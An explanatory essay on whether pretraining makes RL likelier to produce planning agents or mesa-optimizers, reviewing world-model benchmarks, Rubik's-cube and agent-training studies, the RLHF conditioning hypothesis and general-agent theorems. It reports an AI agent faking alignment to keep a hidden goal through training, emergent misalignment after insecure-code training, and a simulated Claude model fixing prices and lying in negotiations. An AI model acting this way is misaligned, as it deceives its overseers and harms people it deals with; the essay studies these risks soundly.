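Experiments with small models suggest that RL's share of training compute should keep growing as models get larger. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. The optimal share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so these results indicate at most the direction of the trend.

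More compute does not bring a proportional increase in information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 bits of storage per token. If an RL run generated the same number of tokens in a billion episodes of 10,000 tokens each, pass-or-fail rewards would yield at most a billion bits, or one bit per 10,000 tokens.

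Some of the gain from RL may also come from running the same model for longer. Toby Ord argues that RL mainly helps models make productive use of longer outputs. Epoch AI finds this framing useful but calls the data on RL scaling thin. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL model's answers were twice as long as the base model's.

A billion bits is small compared with the size of a frontier model, but it could describe a thousand world models the size of the one in the worked example. For runs of this size, evidence for reuse has to come from studies of the models' internals, and so far researchers have done most of those studies on small models.

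## What must a policy still learn about the effects of its actions?

Most pretraining text describes what people did and what happened next. A policy needs to know what will happen if it takes an action itself, and the outcome can be different.

Suppose a coding agent comes across a file called legacy.py and considers deleting it. In records of software projects, the tests usually pass after a deletion like this, because developers tend to check that nothing needs a file before they remove it. A model that predicts such records well will therefore expect the tests to pass. But this agent hasn't checked anything. Say that half of all such files are still in use, and that developers are careful enough that 95% of the files they delete are not. Then

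$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{delete}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{pass} \mid do(\text{delete})) = 0.5.$$

The first number is how often the tests pass in records where a developer deleted the file. The second, written in the notation of causal inference, is how often they would pass if someone deleted such a file regardless of whether anything uses it. Unlike the agent's own decision, a developer's decision to delete a file is evidence that the file is safe to delete.

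A pretrained model can still correctly predict the effect of deleting a file if the text contains enough information. Some records show a developer searching for uses of the file before deleting it, while others show a careless deletion and the errors that followed. According to Zhu, training on records of actions and their results can further improve a language model's predictions of what actions do.

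### What the prompt leaves out

The result of an action also depends on the state of the environment, which a language model doesn't see directly. In a slightly simplified form, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the probability of the next observation $o'$ as

$$P(o' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} \Omega(o' \mid s')\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action, $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and $\Omega$ gives the probability of what the agent then observes. In the example, $s$ includes every line of code that uses legacy.py. A real repository may be too large for one prompt, so the prompt may omit the one line that matters.

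This gap adds little to the policy's description length because the agent can search the repository when it needs to, just as the path-finder in the first section could read the maze from its input. The harder parts are knowing how the environment responds and working out what that implies for the current state. In the worked example, missing knowledge of how the environment responds is part of $W$, the part of the world model that still needs describing, while the connection cost $c$ covers the machinery for applying knowledge the base model already has.

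### Current models as simulators

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out the result of an action when they have the relevant facts. The test used 400 tool calls from 167 simulated software systems, such as one that manages a mutual fund's holdings. Each model received the system's recorded state, the call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the message the tool would return and every change to the stored state. The correct answers came from running the code.

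Seven leading models from around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost always predicted the state correctly when a call changed nothing. When a call did change something, they predicted the new state exactly in only 10% to 23% of cases. Their accuracy was 36% to 72% when there was one change, but at most 4% when there were five. Their overall scores of 32.5% to 42.3% overstate how well they predict changes, because always predicting "no change" would have scored 25%.

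The models often predicted the message correctly but got the state wrong. Among calls that made at least three changes, four of the models had the message exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where they had the state wrong. In those cases, the prediction would be good enough for a policy that only had to anticipate the next message, but a search that planned a second call would start from the wrong state. Even at 72% accuracy per step, three predictions in a row would all be right only 37% of the time if the errors were independent.

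The scoring is strict, since one wrong field makes the whole state wrong even if it wouldn't affect any plan. Some fields, such as timestamps, also depend on when the code runs. The main comparison ran the models without extended reasoning, which would probably help them step through code. But missing knowledge of the environment can explain few of these failures, because the prompt contained both the state and the code. The models mostly lacked a reliable way to connect that information to their predictions.

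Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other systems. It scored 45.3%, better than any of the seven larger models. The test systems were new to it, so it must have learned something general about working out state changes. But it too was nearly always wrong when there were five or more changes.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a broader test that scores predictions more leniently. It uses 2,170 examples from agents working in terminals, code repositories, search engines and graphical interfaces. Models had to predict what the agent saw next, and another language model graded each prediction against the real observation without penalizing errors in unpredictable details, such as process numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.59. Predictions were strongest on format and consistency and weakest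 on factual accuracy. Every model did worst on search, where the top score was 37.82 and where models cannot work out a web page's current contents by reasoning alone.

*WMLLM* (2026) similarly summarizes other recent tests as showing that language models can predict well over a few steps but become unreliable over many steps without extra training or structure.

### Rubik's Cubes

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) studied whether a better model of what actions do makes RL more effective. They trained small transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes, using 8 layers for 2×2×2 cubes and 16 layers for the standard 3×3×3 cubes.

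In standard training, a network received the colours of a scrambled cube and learned to predict the moves of a shortest solution. This resembles learning from expert text, because the network is shown only good moves and never the cube that results from them. Other networks began with state training. They received a scrambled cube and a series of random moves, and learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, using the correct colours as labels. The researchers then removed the output layers that predicted colours and trained the rest of the network on solutions. A third group of networks learned both tasks together. In the RL stage, each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it solved the cube and 0 if it didn't.

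For the larger cubes, the networks solved these shares of the test set, with up to three moves more than the shortest solution allowed:

| Training before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| States first, then solutions | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| States and solutions together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

Using the RL stage's cubes for more training on solutions instead raised accuracy by only about one point or less. State training also changed what the networks relied on. Probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from networks with this training, and when the researchers overwrote a network's internal representation of the state with that of a different cube, these networks more often chose a good move for the new cube.

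State training clearly produced better solvers, but its effect on the gain from RL is harder to judge. RL added 2.2 points to the network trained only on solutions, and 4.4 and 3.9 points to the other two. Relative to accuracy before RL, those gains are 15%, 19% and 15%.

Gupta and colleagues trained 41 versions of each network, varying the amount of state training but keeping the same short fine-tuning and RL stages. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from RL was $r = 0.80$ for the small cubes and 0.35 for the larger ones. The correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when the seven versions with the lowest probe accuracy were excluded.

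The reason for setting those versions aside depends on cube size. On the small cubes, they solved almost nothing, so RL had almost no successes to reinforce. On the larger cubes, they started from low accuracy and had plenty of room to improve.

The effects behind the two correlations also differ greatly in size. On the small cubes, RL added an average of 0.6 points for the versions with the lowest probe accuracy and 23.9 points for those with the highest. On the larger cubes, it added an average of 5.6 points for the excluded versions and between 4.7 and 6.0 points for the rest. The version with no state training gained 6.4 points, and the one with the most gained 6.1. State training helped on the larger cubes mainly by giving RL a much better starting point. On cubes at most 11 moves from solved, accuracy after RL was 18.5% with no state training and 44.4% with the most.

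Even the strong link on the small cubes is only a correlation. Versions with more state training also had more training overall, which may have improved something other than the representation the probes measured.

Another experiment split a fixed amount of data between state training and fine-tuning. With long training, accuracy was highest when about an eighth of the data went to state training. Beyond that, the loss of fine-tuning data outweighed the benefit of more state training. The best share for state training was larger when training was short.

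These networks had very little to learn about what moves do, measured in bits. A quarter turn of one face sends each of the 54 squares to a definite place, which takes about $54 \times \log_2 54 \approx 311$ bits to record. All six faces take less than 1,900 bits, and the other turns repeat these. The networks started with no knowledge of cubes, yet they learned the effects of moves much better with explicit labels than from solutions alone. Evidently, a network won't necessarily learn a rule in training just because the rule has a short description. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the networks were small and the puzzle has fixed rules and states that researchers can label exactly.

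### Learning from the results of one's own actions

A language-model agent sees what happens after each of its actions, although nobody labels the hidden state of the world for it. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use these observations as a training signal in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. They argue that language models often fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions because pretraining on fixed text emphasizes language more than acting.

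They first let the model act in an environment and record each history, action and next observation. The model then reads the history and the action, reasons about them, and writes a prediction $\hat{s}$ of the next observation $s$. The reward in its basic form is

$$r(\hat{s}, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\hat{s}, s) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $d$ measures the difference in meaning between the two texts, using another model's numerical representations of them. A prediction can therefore earn the reward without matching the observation word for word. Training leaves out most of the predictions that are too easy. After this stage, the same network can go through ordinary RL for success at the task.

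The main tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to solve customers' problems. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the first and Qwen3-8B for the second. Average success rates were:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction by RL | 32.6% | 38.8% |
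| RL for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Supervised prediction, then RL for success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Prediction by RL, then RL for success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Training the policy with RL to predict improved success by 19.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ²-Bench, although the reward did not depend on task success. Doing this before ordinary RL improved success by 6.9 and 5.7 points over ordinary RL alone. On ALFWorld, the final results were better than those of methods that learn from expert demonstrations (at most 83.3%), and on τ²-Bench they were close to the best of those methods (45.0%).

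A control model trained on the same data, with a reward only for well-formed output, reached just 15.1% and 32.2%, so more practice with the environment doesn't explain these gains. The comparison with supervised prediction is harder to interpret, because those models learned to predict without reasoning. On ALFWorld, a policy can learn to do well without explicit training in prediction, since RL for task success alone produced most of the improvement.

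Human raters judged 11% of the ALFWorld predictions adequate before training and 67% afterwards. On τ²-Bench, the share rose from 13% to 61%. The raters didn't know which model had written each prediction.

Training on ALFWorld used 15,813 examples twice, with eight attempts per example each time. This produced about 253,000 rewards of at most one bit each, so the rewards supplied at most about 32 kilobytes of new information, a quarter of the size of the million-bit world model in the worked example. This isn't a strict limit on the new information from training, because the histories in the prompts add more.

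Much of the improvement looks like better access to existing knowledge. In one example, the trained model had to predict what it would see at a kitchen counter, and it listed a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It had no information about what was there, but language models already learn in pretraining what people keep on kitchen counters. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as those with made-up tool names or wrong arguments, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, though the prompt had described the tools all along. The model probably also learned some conventions of each environment, such as the form of a tool's reply.

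A small trial on Terminal-Bench, a harder test of command-line work, fits this reading. Tool errors fell from 41.8% to 31.6%, but the success rate rose only from 3.1% to 5.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute the low score to the base model's lack of knowledge about large codebases and complex code, which training in prediction evidently hadn't provided.

The Qwen team's transfer experiment more clearly separates what a model knows from how well it uses that knowledge. The team used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model, with no previous special training as a simulator, to predict terminal output. Its score on terminal tasks rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 steps. Its scores also rose in two domains it was not trained on, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search and from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering. These gains appeared within the first 10 steps. Terminal output can hardly have taught the model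 what search engines return, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. Part of the gain may come from writing answers in the style of an environment, since the graders score format and realism as well as facts.

The team's full training programme also used more than 10 million recorded environment interactions. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the programme raised the 35-billion-parameter model's average test score from 47.73 to 56.39, and a 397-billion-parameter model's from 54.74 to 58.71. The larger model started higher and gained less than half as much, as we would expect if its pretraining had already covered more of what the programme teaches. But the same team created both the models and the test.

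### A separate dynamics model

In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) add a second network to learn the environment's dynamics from scratch, rather than improve the language model's own predictions. They argue that a language model can identify actions that sound sensible, but has not learned how a particular environment responds to them over many steps.

The new network compresses the recent history into a list of numbers, $z$, and learns to predict the next $z$ and the reward for each possible action. A planner can then use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and spends more effort on the promising ones. The language model only influences the first action in each sequence. There, the search starts from a mixture of two sets of probabilities,

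$$P(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, \pi_{\text{WM}}(a) + \alpha\, \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ during training. The first set comes from the new network and the second from the language model. Later actions depend on the new network alone, because the imagined states have no text for the language model to read. The dynamics network also estimates how good each state is, and the researchers use these estimates to fine-tune the language model.

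The main baseline, UniZero, plans with the same kind of dynamics network but has no language model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct added, the agent reached high scores much sooner in two of four text adventure games and higher final scores in the other two. On BabyAI, a set of 18 simple grid-world tasks, a 7-billion-parameter version reached an average return of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for UniZero. The difference was large on one task that requires combining several skills, where Xiong and colleagues report that their model scored 0.96 and UniZero failed to learn.

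In one text adventure game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and coming back out. The dynamics network still favoured north, but the language model strongly favoured west, which the current description gave as the way back to the hallway. Mixing the two got the agent out of the loop. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the search. A language model without fine-tuning helped the agent early on but later limited its performance.

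In PriorZero, pretraining supplies none of the dynamics model, so the second network has to learn all of $W$ from experience. The language model only shortens the search for good actions. This follows from the design, so it isn't evidence that the language model had no useful knowledge of the dynamics. PriorZero also compares an approach in which a language model predicts the transitions itself, and its scores stayed low on the one game shown. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between language models, which predict one token at a time, and planners, which need one prediction per action. If that's right, the main obstacle is connecting the language model to the planner, and if this is difficult enough, it can cancel the whole benefit of pretraining.

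## Does a free world model make a mesa-optimizer more likely?

Connecting a language model to a separate planner may be hard, but the model might already contain a planner, because it learned to predict people, who plan. If RL can redirect that planning toward choosing the model's own outputs, it produces a mesa-optimizer while adding very few bits of information.

### Borrowed planning machinery

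In the worked example, a free world model reduces the number of bits needed to specify a search policy from 1,010,050 to 10,050, of which 10,000 describe the search procedure.

In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give a reason to think that much of the search procedure, like the world model, could come from pretraining. The people who write text often pursue goals over months or years. To predict the emails of someone organizing a wedding, for example, it helps to work backward from the date to when the invitations must go out. So a very good predictor should have machinery for long-term optimization, even though pretraining only rewards it for predicting the next token.

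RL often rewards a model for results that depend on many earlier choices. Gradient descent could then redirect the existing machinery from predicting people's choices to making the model's own. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be relatively easy, and especially likely with RL fine-tuning. Suppose redirecting the machinery takes 500 bits, compared with 10,000 for a new search procedure. With 50 bits for the goal, the search policy takes only 550 additional bits. Connecting the machinery to the world model should also take few bits, because machinery that predicts how people plan must already use the world model.

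The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model contains a planner because it predicts planners. Often the text states the plan, or the writer follows a routine, and the model can predict the next step just by knowing what people usually do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* itself argues that a model will probably simulate a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than the rest of the world, because further detail brings diminishing returns in accuracy. Planning could be limited in the same way, and a model might anticipate familiar plans a few steps ahead but be unable to make an unfamiliar one. However, Hubinger and colleagues are thinking of models that match people across many tasks, and they consider it implausible that such a model could predict people without any optimization.

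### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The same researchers also describe how RL could leave a model without a goal of its own. They discuss RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments determine the reward. Under what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the tuned model is still a predictor, and training has only selected what it conditions its predictions on.

A prompt explicitly sets a condition on what a base model predicts. If a document begins "Lecture notes by a professor of chemistry", the model predicts what would follow in such a document. RL could have a similar effect without stating the condition. If raters prefer accurate and polite answers, training might select the condition "the writer is an accurate and polite expert", and the model would continue to predict what that writer says. Zhu makes the related general point that conditional prediction can provide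 both a world model and a policy without a separate model for each.

The hypothesis matters for safety because, if it is true, developers could choose a condition that leads to safe behaviour. If RL has instead produced an agent that optimizes for reward, changing the condition may not change the agent's goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and point out that the two outcomes are very hard to tell apart.

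Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a broader version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

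Conditioning explains both results. Suppose a base model starts out 90% confident that the Assistant is a careful expert, with 9% for a careless programmer and 1% for a malicious one. If these characters would write insecure code unasked with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, one example raises the probability of malice from 1% to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%.$$

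If the user asks for insecure code and all three characters would comply, the example provides no evidence about which of them is writing, so the probability stays at 1%.

Other evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the plain text "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a notebook file, much as a base model would. This counts against a separate agent that is always active. But Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model predicted the preferred result 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

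Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions even where it wasn't writing as the Assistant. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model wrote the user's message, and this wouldn't require a second agent. Still, a pure predictor has no reason to expect a coin to land in the Assistant's favour, and the researchers conclude that the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong.

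### How conditioning could give way to an agent

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail, which differ in how much the result of training depends on where training started and the order in which the model learned things.

If the path training takes matters a lot, the danger is that RL repurposes the model's simulation of a person. RL for helpfulness might first lead the model to simulate a particular helpful person, including their memories, moods and mistakes. Most of these details earn no reward, so gradient descent could gradually remove them and keep the core of the simulation, the process that works out how to get things done. The model would then use this process directly to choose its outputs.

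If the path training takes matters little and training tends to end up at the simplest solution, the danger is that the condition RL selects may be long. A tuned model has to store that condition in its weights, whereas a prompt supplies its condition when the model runs. "A helpful expert" might take 200 bits, but a condition that captures every preference of a large group of raters might take 20,000. A search policy with a simple goal could be shorter, at 10,050 bits in the worked example, because it could work out what the raters want each time it ran. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly worried about an agent that does this in order to get through training with some other goal intact.

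They think conditioning is much more likely to survive if the result of training depends on the path it takes, because training then starts from a model that really is predictive. Developers could also mix pretraining with RL or add a KL penalty to preserve the model's ability to predict text in general. Deleting the predictor would then increase the training loss. These measures wouldn't guarantee that the model uses the predictor to choose its actions, since a KL penalty is the same for any two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

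The small updates that Morris and colleagues trained leave little room for a long condition. The smallest had 208 bits, about as many as the invented figure for "a helpful expert". If conditioning is the right description, a short condition was evidently enough for those tasks. But an update of that size might also be able to redirect planning machinery, so the size doesn't settle whether training conditioned the model or redirected its planning.

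### Imitating a competent person

The imitation policy is the strongest alternative to search. It does what the base model predicts a certain kind of competent person would do, and it needs new bits only to specify which kind. Suppose this takes 200 bits, while describing the person from scratch would take 2,000,000, because that description has to include what the person knows about the world as well as how they think.

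The table compares this policy with the others for 20,000 situations. The lookup policy still takes 10 bits per situation from scratch and 2 bits given the base model.

| Policy | From scratch (bits) | Given the base model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Search | 1,010,050 | 10,050 |
| Search with borrowed planning machinery | 1,010,050 | 550 |
| Imitation | 2,000,200 | 200 |
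| Imitation with 1,000 corrections | 2,010,200 | 10,200 |

Search is about half as long as imitation when both are written from scratch, but 50 times as long when both can use the base model. Pretraining shortens search a lot, but it shortens imitation even more, so in this comparison it counts against a mesa-optimizer.

Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect imitation to be this easy. If a model can simulate many people with different goals, training can produce many behaviours by selecting which person it simulates. AI assistants are also trained almost entirely on conversations in which the desired behaviour is something a knowledgeable, ethical person might plausibly do.

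One reply is that people aren't good enough to imitate, because RL can reward results that no one in the training data could achieve. Imitation then needs corrections. If each correction takes 10 bits, search with a new procedure becomes shorter than imitation after 985 corrections. If the person does badly in 5% of situations, that happens above 19,700 situations. If the connection takes 20,000 bits, the threshold rises to 2,985 corrections, or 59,700 situations.

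Another reply is that competent people plan, so a policy that imitates them might plan too, which weakens the contrast between imitation and search. If the base model predicts a planner by doing the same kind of planning, the imitation policy contains a search toward the simulated person's goals. It may even count as a mesa-optimizer under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A human character could do all of this, so the behaviour doesn't require a goal from outside the character.

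The same planning machinery would also shorten the description of direct search. In the table, search with borrowed machinery becomes shorter than imitation after 35 corrections, compared with 985 for search with new machinery. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether the base model contains a planner that RL can redirect. The remaining difference between 200 and 550 bits is too small to mean much, because a change of programming language could reverse it.

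Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, the router view. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that selects whichever character is likely to hold the user's attention. The mechanism would in effect search over characters, even if none of them wants to be engaging. They expect it to be crude and to fail in unfamiliar situations, and each response would still look like something a character might say. It would be a limited mesa-optimizer and would need little machinery of its own, because the characters would produce nearly all of the behavior.

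### Does every general policy need a world model?

The compression argument depends on the assumption that only policies that search need a world model. But a policy that can achieve many different goals may need the same knowledge whether or not it searches. In that case, a free world model shortens the description of a policy that doesn't search about as much as that of one that does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the current state and chooses each action deterministically, based on the history so far and a goal.

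A simple goal is to reach one of a given set of states, either eventually or at the next step. Harder goals combine several simple goals in a sequence or let the agent choose between sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1 - \delta)$ times the best possible chance.

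Let $p$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For any $n > 1$, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n = 51$ and about 0.011 when $n = 5{,}001$. The bound is proportionally much weaker for rare events. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 51$, it allows an error of 0.007, seven times the true probability, so the agent needn't know much about unlikely outcomes.

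The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot turns a stiff door handle, which opens the door 70% of the time. The robot can meet its goal by pressing a blue button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or by pressing a red button and then having it open more than $k$ times. Red is better when $k = 6$, with a 65% chance of success, and blue is better when $k = 7$, with a 62% chance. An ideal agent switches from red to blue at $k = 7$, so we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole set of probabilities without looking inside the agent.

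This only works if the agent looks more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach in its next step even if nothing useful about the individual probabilities can be learned from its policy. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

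This has a direct consequence for description length. If a short program can extract the world model from the policy, the policy can't be much shorter than the world model:

$$K(\text{policy}) \ge K(\text{world model}) - K(\text{extraction program}) - O(1).$$

If the world model takes 1,000,000 bits and the extraction program takes 10,000, any policy this general takes at least about 990,000 bits. A lookup table with 10-bit entries would need at least 99,000 entries to be that long. In the worked example, a lookup policy was shorter than search when there were fewer than 101,005 situations, but almost all of those shorter tables are too small to be general in this sense. Among general policies, then, search had little length disadvantage for pretraining to remove.

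The base model also shares the information in the world model with all of these policies, so by the definition of the discount they should all benefit. But given the base model, the shortest description of a large table of good actions may be a program that plans with the base model's world model and records the results. A network that stores the table entry by entry doesn't get that saving. Whether the rival receives the discount therefore depends on whether we count the bits needed to describe its behaviour or its mechanism.

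### Later versions of the theorem

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Policies may now choose at random, as language models usually do, and the agent may see only part of the state. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that picked one of the two bets by flipping a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent and reveal nothing. For goals of depth $2n + 1$, the bound is

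$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

At depth 101, with $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this allows an error of about 0.13, compared with 0.08 under the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't choose at random, a far smaller set of goals is enough, namely those with only two alternatives. The error then shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

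Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, so these results don't show that the agent searches. The gap is clear in the test goals, which have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that once the agent has chosen its first action, it can therefore do no better than move at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to work out which of two outcomes is more likely. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly, or if the goals referred to what it observes rather than to the true state.

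An agent that plans might not have a separate world model and planner. *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* points out that an agent's code may mix inferring the state of the world with deciding what to do about it. We could then recover a world model from the agent's behaviour without finding any part of the agent that a search procedure uses.

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that trained policies aren't this general. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real agents tend to be close to optimal only at the critical transitions that decide whether they succeed. Where an agent isn't competent, a different world model could explain the same policy equally well. For example, a coding agent's behaviour might show that it knows what running the tests does, without showing whether it knows what happens when several servers restart in an unusual order.

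For narrow policies of this kind, search may require a world model that rules and habits don't need, so a free world model helps search. But rules and habits may also cover a narrow job in few bits, which leaves less for search to compress.

### The cost of running a search

A search that takes few bits to describe may still take too long to run, and it may not fit within the fixed amount of computation a language model has for each token. Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs ten of them to predict the result of one action. It can then predict at most six results in sequence before producing a token. If it compares 30 actions at each of three steps, it has to process 27,000 sequences in parallel.

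This is the basis of Ivan Vendrov's argument that a fixed amount of computation favours heuristics over search. johnswentworth replies that people with this worry often picture a very wasteful kind of search, which generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a gap in the calendar first, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever they'll be. With ten decisions and ten options for each, there are 10 billion complete plans, but someone who can settle the decisions one at a time considers only 100 options.

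johnswentworth also suggests that useful heuristics depend on the environment much more than on the goal. The straight-line distance to a shop helps with planning any trip, whatever it's for. If so, a base model could supply these heuristics along with its world model, and they would make search cheaper both to describe and to run. Vendrov said the essay had substantially raised his expectation that systems like A* would emerge (A* is an algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial route to extend). He thought the recursive structure of search, in which each problem breaks down into smaller ones, would favour it further only in networks that feed their results back into themselves, and transformers don't do this within a single token.

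Written reasoning changes this, because a model that writes 2,000 tokens before it answers runs its 60 layers 2,000 times, or 120,000 layers in sequence, and the text stores the intermediate results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that step-by-step reasoning should let a model solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. The search procedure can also be very short when the model carries it out in writing. The instruction "list ten options, score each and pick the best" has 46 characters, or 368 bits before any compression, which is in line with the 500 bits assumed for borrowed machinery.

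The extra computation can still reduce the reward. If training deducts 0.0001 from the reward for each token, 2,000 tokens of search reduce it by 0.2. When success earns a reward of 1, the search is only worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. Training might also replace the search with a learned response wherever the search keeps returning the same answer.

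Written reasoning also helps with imitation, since people work through problems on paper. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a model that reasons step by step may still be predicting a reasoner, and how far we can trust the reasoning then depends on which reasoner it predicts. A search carried out in written reasoning could therefore belong to an imitated character or to an agent that RL has created, and it takes about the same number of tokens either way.

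### Can gradient descent reach it?

RL may fail to produce even a short, fast search policy, because it can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a base model weighs its options in writing in 5% of attempts, and succeeds 40% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If each round of training makes behaviours more common in proportion to their success rate, the odds of weighing options double every round. The share of attempts that include it rises from 5% to 63% after five rounds and 98% after ten. If the base model did this only once in a billion attempts, RL would almost certainly never have a successful example to reinforce.

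A search that runs entirely in the network's activations is harder for RL to produce, because its parts add little reward until they work together. If a base model that predicts planners already contains all of these parts, gradient descent only has to strengthen the effect that comparing options has on the output. But if the base model has only learned how plans usually continue, the missing parts have to develop during RL, which provides far less information than pretraining.

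Training can reach imitation more easily than either kind of search, because the base model already imitates. Marks and colleagues think deep learning probably tends to reuse existing mechanisms, and compare this to the evolution of the vertebrate forelimb, in which the same bones became arms, wings and flippers. On this view, training would adapt the base model's ability to simulate people before it built a new kind of agent. The analogy makes reuse plausible, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent would still reuse existing mechanisms when doing so earns less reward.

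RL can produce capable behaviour without any people to imitate. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. They expect much larger RL runs to create more opportunities for agency that doesn't come from a simulated character. One reader in the forum discussion of *The persona selection model* considered this question especially important, and cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training for agency starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes pretraining in compute. Marks and colleagues say their picture didn't seem to become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but this is only their impression.

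### When the discount changes which policy wins

Write $D$ for a policy's discount. The base model causes search to overtake a rival only if

$$0 < K(\text{search}) - K(\text{rival}) < D(\text{search}) - D(\text{rival}).$$

Search becomes shorter than a rival that was shorter from scratch only if the base model's discount for search exceeds its discount for the rival by more than the original difference in length. In the table, this happens with the lookup policy. Search starts out 810,050 bits longer, but its discount is 840,000 bits larger than the lookup policy's. The reverse happens with imitation, which is longer than search from scratch but shorter once the base model is available.

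Imitation can lose this advantage if the reward requires results that people seldom achieve, in so many situations that the corrections add up. Customer support probably doesn't qualify, because a good support agent already does most of what earns reward. Marks and colleagues suggest that characters might stop being a good fit for training in very unfamiliar settings, such as working with data from industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But the base model knows least about the world in those same settings. If a tenth of the world model in the worked example is missing, search requires 100,000 more bits, and it overtakes imitation only when imitation needs more than 10,985 corrections, where 985 were enough before.

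A free world model is therefore most likely to favour search where people have described in great detail how things work but still choose badly because there are too many combinations to consider. Examples include scheduling, mathematical proof and making software run faster. A program can usually check the results of these tasks, which also makes them convenient for RL.

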